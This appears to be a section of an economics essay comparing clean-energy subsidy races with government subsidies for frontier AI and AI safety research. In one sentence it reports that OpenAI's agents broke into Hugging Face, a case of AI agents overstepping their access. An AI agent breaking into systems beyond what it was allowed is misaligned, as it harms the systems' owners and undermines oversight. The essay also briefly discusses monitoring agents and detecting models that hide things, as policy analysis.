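Direct subsidies are unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause. Private money pays for most of their work, and although they benefit from tax breaks on data centres, their stated reasons concern competitors and politics. Competition between states could still have contributed if the desire to beat China made the US government less willing to regulate and developers concluded that their rivals would face no rules. Anthropic's second reason fits this account, but it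 is only one company's explanation of its own conduct.

A credible study would compare subsidised developers with similar unsubsidised ones, before and after the subsidy. Suppose a subsidised developer cut the safety share of its compute from 6% to 5%, while similar developers without a subsidy cut theirs from 6% to 4%. The subsidy may have prevented a larger cut. The comparison would fail if governments had chosen to subsidise the developer that was already more careful. It would also mislead if the other developers cut safety because their rival had received a subsidy, as happens in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Researchers would then mistake harm to the rivals' safety effort for a benefit to the recipient's.

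Public compute offers the best chance to avoid the selection problem. Where officials score applications and fund those above a cut-off, researchers could compare applicants just above it with those just below, who should be otherwise nearly identical. A government could also choose at random which recipients must spend part of their allocation on safety tests. If the safety share typically varied by five percentage points between recipients, detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 100 recipients in each group. A trial of that size is feasible with start-ups and university teams, but there are far too few frontier developers.

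To measure how subsidies affect safety effort, researchers would have to follow the same companies through many training runs and record the compute, staff time and days of testing devoted to safety in each. They could more easily separate the effect of subsidies from that of a new competitor or a change of government if the subsidies began on different dates for reasons unrelated to safety. Only the companies now hold the records of safety effort. The auditors that the Accord calls for could collect them in the same form at every signatory, though the Accord does not require this.

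## What clean-energy subsidy races show, and where the comparison fails

Nobody has measured how subsidies affect AI safety work, but economists have studied the solar industry, where governments competed with subsidies and much of the world gained. Between 2004 and 2019 the price of solar panels fell by 91%, while local governments in China were paying companies to make and install them. Countries that had paid no subsidies could buy the cheaper panels too. VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?*, a summary by economists who studied the Chinese subsidies, argues that one country's industrial policy can do a great deal against climate change without an international agreement. If AI worked the same way, a subsidy race might be beneficial.

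That hope is justified only if the subsidies caused much of the fall in costs and AI resembles clean energy in the ways that made the fall good for everyone. The evidence for the first condition is fairly strong.

### Chinese cities and the price of solar panels

China's solar subsidies were partly a race between its own cities. City officials have better career prospects if their local economy grows, so they competed to build up promising industries. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) reports 78 city-level solar subsidies in a database of Chinese regulations. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one. Most of the policies paid for installing panels, 27 paid for making them, and 12 of those 27 also paid for research.

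The researchers compared each of these cities with a mix of cities that never subsidised solar, weighted so that both had followed similar paths before the subsidy. After a city adopted a subsidy, its companies filed 64% more solar patents, or about 8.4 more a year. Production, exports and the number of solar companies also rose, and the gains lasted. Subsidies for making panels did more for local industry than subsidies for installing them, though installation subsidies reduced local air pollution.

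A city can gain by luring companies from its neighbours without benefiting the country as a whole. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues therefore built an economic model in which cities trade, take business from each other and learn from each other's research. In the model, local subsidies account for 38% of the solar industry's revenue growth and half of the fall in solar prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or twice that if the value of lower carbon emissions is included.

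The city comparison is more reliable than the national figures, which depend on how the model represents trade and learning. The finding that research subsidies gave the best value also depends on the model. No city in the data subsidized research without also subsidizing production, so the researchers had to use the model to separate the two. Their $1.65 figure excludes foreign manufacturers, and VoxChina leaves out what happened to solar industries elsewhere. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

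### Who gained from battery subsidies

A subsidy in one country can lower costs in others mainly through learning by doing, the fall in unit cost that comes with accumulated production. Battery plants have hundreds of settings, which engineers improve through practice. Tesla and Panasonic's plant in Nevada at first scrapped 80–90% of what it made and took years to cut that to 15%.

Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, measured this learning with data on electric cars and their battery suppliers in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020. Battery costs are trade secrets, so the researchers estimated them from car prices. Efficient suppliers also sell more batteries, which makes experience look more useful than it is. The researchers corrected for this by using differences in subsidies, because a supplier whose customers sold cars in countries with generous subsidies gained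 experience faster for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency.

Barwick and colleagues first estimated that each doubling of a battery supplier's total output cut its unit cost by 7.5%, then revised the figure to 9.2%. Ten doublings would cut costs by 54% at the first rate and 62% at the second. In the earlier version of their paper, this learning explains 35.5% of the fall in battery costs, and industry-wide technical progress explains another 39.9%. Subsidies and learning reinforced each other. Together they raised worldwide sales of electric cars by 170%, while subsidies without learning would have raised them by about 30%.

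Much of the benefit from American and European electric-car subsidies went to other countries. The United States spent $13.1 billion on subsidies for buyers, which produced a worldwide gain of $16.5 billion after subtracting the cost. The United States and Canada kept 49% of that gain, while Japan and South Korea, which made many of the batteries, received 28%. European governments spent $16.4 billion for a worldwide gain of $11.6 billion, of which the EU kept only 26%, or about $3 billion. China kept 93% of the gains from its subsidies because it imported few electric cars and its carmakers bought Chinese batteries.

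Other Chinese measures did hurt foreign companies. From 2016 to 2019, a car qualified for Chinese subsidies only if its battery came from an approved domestic supplier. This "whitelist" shifted production from Japanese and South Korean companies to Chinese ones, whose costs were higher at the time. Other countries lost $5.9 billion as a result. According to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy, the Chinese suppliers BYD and CATL then cut their costs faster than Panasonic and Samsung. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China itself would have lost from the policy if it had started five years later, when companies had less left to learn.

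The hopeful case therefore applies much better to subsidies that buyers could spend on foreign products than to those reserved for domestic ones. In *Clean Growth* (2023), Costas Arkolakis and Conor Walsh study the effects of cheaper solar and wind power and consider policies including the American Inflation Reduction Act. Congress cut back many of that law's tax credits in July 2025, but manufacturers keep whatever they learned while the credits lasted.

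### A subsidy race in which both sides gain

In *Transition to a Green Economy*, Baek (2023) asks whether two governments that compete with green subsidies end up better or worse off. In the model, the United States and the EU subsidise companies that make equipment such as solar panels and wind turbines. With more companies in the industry, a breakthrough that raises productivity by 30% arrives sooner. A subsidy brings the breakthrough forward at home but delays it abroad, because foreign companies lose business.

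| Who subsidises | Subsidy rate | US welfare | EU welfare | Global emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 21% | +3.41% | −0.25% | −2.45% |
| EU only | 19% | −2.89% | +3.41% | −1.72% |
| Both, in competition | 24–33% | +5.57% to +6.07% | +5.57% to +6.07% | −7.15% to −9.58% |
| Both, in cooperation | 36% | +6.09% | +6.09% | −10.17% |

A subsidy by one side alone harms the other, as in strategic trade theory. But when both subsidise, both do better than if neither had, and emissions fall several times as much as when only one does. They do slightly better still if they cooperate, which means subsidising more. A competing government spends too little because it ignores the cleaner air and cheaper equipment that its subsidy gives the other side.

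The result depends on how much sooner a larger industry reaches its breakthrough. Using data on industries such as chemicals, machinery and motor vehicles, Baek estimates that a 10% larger industry reaches it about 3% sooner. If industry size had no effect on timing, competing governments would choose subsidies of only 10–11%, though 20% would be better for both. The model also leaves out China, which makes most of the world's solar panels. A third competitor with lower costs could take much of the business that American and European subsidies were meant to create.

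Baek suggests economists could apply the same framework to artificial intelligence. They would first need to change one part. In his model, an earlier breakthrough always reduces the harm to both countries because it replaces fossil fuels. If faster AI development raises a shared risk instead, competing governments would subsidise too much, and cooperation would mean spending less.

### Early movers in wind and solar

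European companies led early in both wind and solar power, but kept their lead longer in wind. Voituriez and Balmer (2012), in *The Muddle over Green Race*, traced where each part of the two industries was located. At the end of 2010 the EU had 84 gigawatts of wind power, about twice as much as either China or the United States. Towers and blades make up nearly half of a turbine's cost and are too heavy to ship far, so manufacturers built them close to the wind farms. Foreign companies also had to pass a demanding certification process, and European companies had decades of experience with maintenance, which is done by local teams.

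Solar panels are light and standardised, so buyers choose mainly on price. China's share of world panel production rose from less than 15% in 2006 to more than half in 2010. Japan, previously the leading producer, lost its position within five years. Europe still earned a good deal from solar power because at least half the value of an installation came from work and parts supplied close to the customer. It also made about 80% of the world's inverters, which connect panels to the grid.

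Voituriez and Balmer warned that these advantages might not last, and some did not. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped more than half of the world's inverters in 2024, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Chinese companies also took the top places in BloombergNEF's ranking of turbine makers for that year, though mostly through sales in China. European turbine makers have kept more of their home market than European panel makers did.

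An AI model is easier to move than a solar panel, since anyone with permission can download it or use it over the internet. A data centre is more like a wind farm, because much of the construction and maintenance has to happen on site. Judging by wind and solar, a government that pays for data centres should expect to keep the local jobs longer than any lead in AI models.

### Predicting the winners

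In *Who will win the green race?* (2012), Fankhauser, Bowen and colleagues tried to predict which countries would do well in a greener economy. They studied 110 manufacturing sectors in eight countries, using data mainly from 2005 to 2007. For each sector in each country, they compared the share of patents that were green with the average for that sector across all eight countries. For example, a country scored 2 if 10% of its car patents were green and the average was 5%. They also measured whether the country already exported unusually large amounts of that sector's products.

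The two measures were only weakly related, so many leading exporters were doing little to prepare for greener competition. Only 115 of the 880 country-sector combinations scored above average on both. Japan had above-average green innovation in 61 of 110 sectors, the most of any country studied. Fankhauser and colleagues judged it best placed, followed by Germany.

Their forecast for cars has not held up. France, Germany and Japan looked strong in both patents and exports, and the researchers thought the existing order might last. They noted that Chinese companies hoped to break into the market with green technology but found no sign of this in the data. In 2023 China overtook Japan as the world's largest car exporter. *The Demise of the Global ICE (internal combustion engine) Industry* describes this as part of a wider pattern in which newcomers displace companies that depend on an older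 technology. A government that picks one of today's leaders as its national champion in AI could make the same mistake.

Fankhauser and colleagues also doubt that countries race the way companies do. If Germany makes better turbines, other countries can buy them and get cheaper electricity. Erick Lachapelle, Robert MacNeil and Matthew Paterson similarly describe a "division of labour" in *The Political Economy of Decarbonisation* (2017). Different countries specialise in research, manufacturing or installing equipment, according to their institutions and existing industries. In this account, a country that stops trying to lead in everything may lose very little.

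AI has a similar division of labour, with American chip designers, Taiwanese factories and Dutch lithography machines. But specialising is riskier in AI than in solar power because a foreign developer can cut off access to a closed model. Governments therefore have a better reason to want some AI capacity of their own.

### Testing the comparison one condition at a time

Governments can have the same incentive to subsidise two industries even when one subsidy race benefits the world and the other harms it. Suppose a subsidy costs a country 2 and brings it benefits of 3, so the country gains 1 by subsidising, whatever its rival does. If each subsidy also gives the other country cleaner air worth 2, each ends up with 3 when both subsidise. If each subsidy instead exposes the other country to a risk equivalent to a loss of 2, each ends up with −1. Spending is the same in both cases, so an observer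 could not tell them apart from spending alone.

The next table applies this test and five others to frontier AI.

| Condition | Clean energy | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on outsiders | Cheaper power, and lower emissions where it replaces fossil fuels | Cheaper and better services, but possibly a higher shared risk | Only if the benefits outweigh the added risk |
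| Who bears a failure | Mostly investors, workers and taxpayers | Possibly people with no part in the project | Not for severe failures |
| What scale does | Lowers costs without making each panel more dangerous | Lowers costs, but also makes systems more capable and possibly harder to control | For costs, not for safety |
| Whether success is measurable | Yes, by the price per watt or unit of electricity | Partly; no test measures the chance of a disaster | Not for safety |
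| Military value | Small for solar panels, larger for batteries | Large | Weakly |
| Whether followers benefit | Yes, by buying cheaper equipment or copying it | Yes, but they may also copy dangerous abilities | Yes, with an added risk |

Who bears a failure also affects how well an industry learns. When the Nevada plant made a bad battery, workers threw it away and engineers adjusted the machines. These failures were frequent and easy to see, and the company paid for them. AI developers also learn from small failures, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but they cannot safely learn to prevent catastrophes by trial and error. A developer that gets better at preventing common faults may still know little about rare and severe ones.

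A subsidy tends to produce whatever the government pays for, so it matters whether officials can measure the result they want. In 2010 Beijing offered solar projects 1 yuan per watt, and an official could check that the panels existed and generated electricity. In 2011 the city of Guilin promised companies 10,000 yuan for having a research centre certified at provincial level, but certification did not necessarily mean better research. AI safety subsidies could easily have the same problem, because governments can count audits and published papers more easily than they can measure a reduction in risk.

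Governments are less willing to let each other buy technology that has military value. European consumers could buy Chinese solar panels even while European manufacturers were going bankrupt, so they benefited quickly from China's subsidies. If governments block trade for military reasons, as the United States does with advanced chips, more of the subsidy money goes into duplicating capacity and less into making products cheaper for everyone.

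Military value varies within clean energy. Armies use batteries in drones, and some Western officials fear that a foreign supplier could use inverters to disrupt the grid. Within AI, chatbots and medical systems may pose little military threat on their own. The comparison with solar panels fits cheap, specialised AI much better than it fits the most capable models, which can help with hacking as well as office work.

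### What does carry over

Three parts of the clean-energy record do apply to AI, because they depend on how governments and companies respond to subsidies rather than on what the subsidised product does.

Governments often match each other's support, as the EU did after the Inflation Reduction Act, although some of the apparent matching in the subsidy records is probably coincidence. The American and Chinese governments should therefore plan for other governments to respond to their AI subsidies with subsidies of their own.

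Subsidised industries also tend to build too much. In *Renewables 2024*, the International Energy Agency expected the world's solar factories to be able to make more than 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year by the end of 2024, over twice the projected demand. Prices collapsed, and Reuters reported that five of China's largest solar companies had cut about 87,000 jobs that year, nearly a third of their workforce.

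Something similar has happened with computing power. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that many new Chinese data centres were idle, citing local reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Demand for AI has grown greatly since then. A glut of solar panels mainly hurts their makers and investors, but a glut of computing power would make it cheaper for anyone to train a model, including the least careful developers. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power can lower or raise the chance of a disaster, depending on how hard it is to keep more capable systems safe.

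Latecomers also catch up. Chinese panel makers overtook Japanese ones within five years, and the best open-weight AI models have trailed closed ones by months. Subsidies probably helped in both cases, but so did the chance to copy what had already worked. A government that spends heavily on a short lead may mostly be paying for advances that its rivals then copy.

### When clean output grows and so does the harm

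Even in clean energy, a subsidy reduces emissions only if clean power replaces dirty power. Suppose a country uses 100 units of coal power and subsidises 20 units of solar. If demand stays at 100, coal use falls to 80. If demand grows to 120, coal use stays the same, and if it grows to 130, coal use rises to 110 even though all the subsidised solar was built. China added a record amount of solar power in 2024, but its fossil-fuel generation still rose slightly. It would probably have risen more without the solar panels, so they had a real benefit, but a smaller one than you would expect from the number installed.

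The same question applies to compute subsidies and safety work. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 5 for safety. A subsidy raises its compute to 200 units, and it uses 8 for safety. Its safety work grows by 60%, but the share falls from 5% to 4%, and its other compute use more than doubles. Whether the public is safer depends on how much more dangerous the new systems are. A government could truthfully report that its subsidy had increased safety research even if overall risk had risen.

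Subsidised compute could also crowd out safety work. Few people can do advanced AI research, and many of them could work on either safety or performance. If cheap compute makes performance researchers more valuable, developers may offer them higher salaries and draw people away from safety teams. But the subsidy could increase safety work if a shortage of compute was limiting those teams. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

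Evidence from the car industry suggests that subsidies for AI performance would mainly improve performance, with little safety work as a by-product. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found in *Industrial Policies and Innovation* that 10% more financial support for electric cars led carmakers and battery producers to innovate about 4% more in electric technology. They found no evidence that the support stimulated innovation in petrol cars. The analogy is loose because petrol and electric cars compete for the same buyers, while customers may want an AI system that is both capable and safe.

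The same study confirmed that companies tend to keep innovating in fields where they already have experience. If this is also true of AI developers, the timing of safety funding matters. A developer that builds a strong safety team early may keep producing useful safety research after the subsidy ends, while one that works only on performance at first may find it harder to shift to safety later.

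### Computer chips as a closer comparison

Semiconductors resemble AI more closely than solar panels do. Armies want advanced chips, a few companies control the hardest steps in making them, and governments restrict who may buy them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), by Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and colleagues, combines a history of the industry, a computer analysis of policy texts and an economic model of chip production.

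They found that government support had been vital to the industry's growth in every major producing country, and that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. Their preliminary estimates show some learning by doing, but less than people commonly believe. Much of what companies learn also reaches other countries, partly because chip designers share knowledge with the foreign factories they work with.

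In an earlier study of memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) found a learning rate of about 20%, more than double the rate for batteries. Companies learned three times as much from making another chip themselves as from a chip made by a rival, but they learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Both studies weaken the case for keeping subsidies strictly national, since a good part of the learning spreads abroad anyway.

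Goldberg and colleagues note, however, that knowledge crosses borders because companies choose to share it through licences, investment and joint research. Companies can stop sharing, and governments can make them stop. The benefits that made the solar race look harmless are therefore less secure in chips, and probably in AI too. Developers can keep a model closed, and export controls can keep chips from a rival.

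The comparison with chip subsidies helps predict how much of a subsidy will be wasted, who will learn from it and whether rivals will respond. It can't show how a subsidy race affects safety, because chips don't become harder to control as they get faster. Goldberg and colleagues also left a simulation of a full subsidy race for later work, so their study doesn't establish whether the world gains when every government subsidises chips at once.

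### The case for subsidising safety like solar power

A defender of the clean-energy comparison can accept all these differences and reply that governments should treat safety research, not AI development, as the counterpart to solar panels. A better way to detect that a model is hiding something could help every developer, just as cheaper panels help every country. It would also lower the shared risk, so the externality would be positive, as it is in clean energy.

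The battery evidence supports part of this. Barwick and colleagues estimate that CATL receives only 22% of the total benefit from its additional learning, while the rest goes to carmakers, drivers and others. Such a company learns less than would be best for society unless someone pays it to do more. A developer that discovers a safety method probably keeps an even smaller share of the benefit, since many of the people the method protects are not the developer's customers. The solar study also favours this approach because it finds that research subsidies give the best value, though that finding comes from a model.

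But governments might not compete to pay for something that benefits everyone equally. In a version of Baek's model where subsidies don't speed up innovation, each government must choose between a large subsidy and none. Each prefers to let the other pay, so neither subsidises, although both would gain more than 7% if both did. If subsidies have a modest effect on innovation, both paying and neither paying are stable outcomes. Each government pays regardless of what the other does only if the effect is strong. A race to fund safety would therefore need some domestic benefit, such as an industry that sells testing and monitoring to developers abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute could help to start such an industry, but a government that expects no domestic benefit will be tempted to wait for others to do the work.

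China changed the battery industry within a few years by using a whitelist to choose which suppliers' products qualified for subsidies. A government could similarly reserve its own AI purchases, or its support for AI customers, for developers that meet a safety standard. Including foreign developers that meet the standard would avoid much of the harm that the whitelist did abroad. The policy would work badly if officials used the standard to protect domestic companies, or if developers could pass just by producing the right documents.

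Better safety methods may also encourage developers to move faster, which in Gan's model cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. Cheap solar power can similarly raise demand for electricity, but subsidies can still be worthwhile if most of the benefit remains. Measuring results is a harder problem, because a government that funds safety research often can't tell which project has reduced the risk, while a solar buyer can compare prices per watt. Some useful safety work is easier to check, such as finding security flaws or raising the share of an AI agent's actions that a developer monitors. Governments could begin by subsidizing that work and support less measurable research through ordinary grants.
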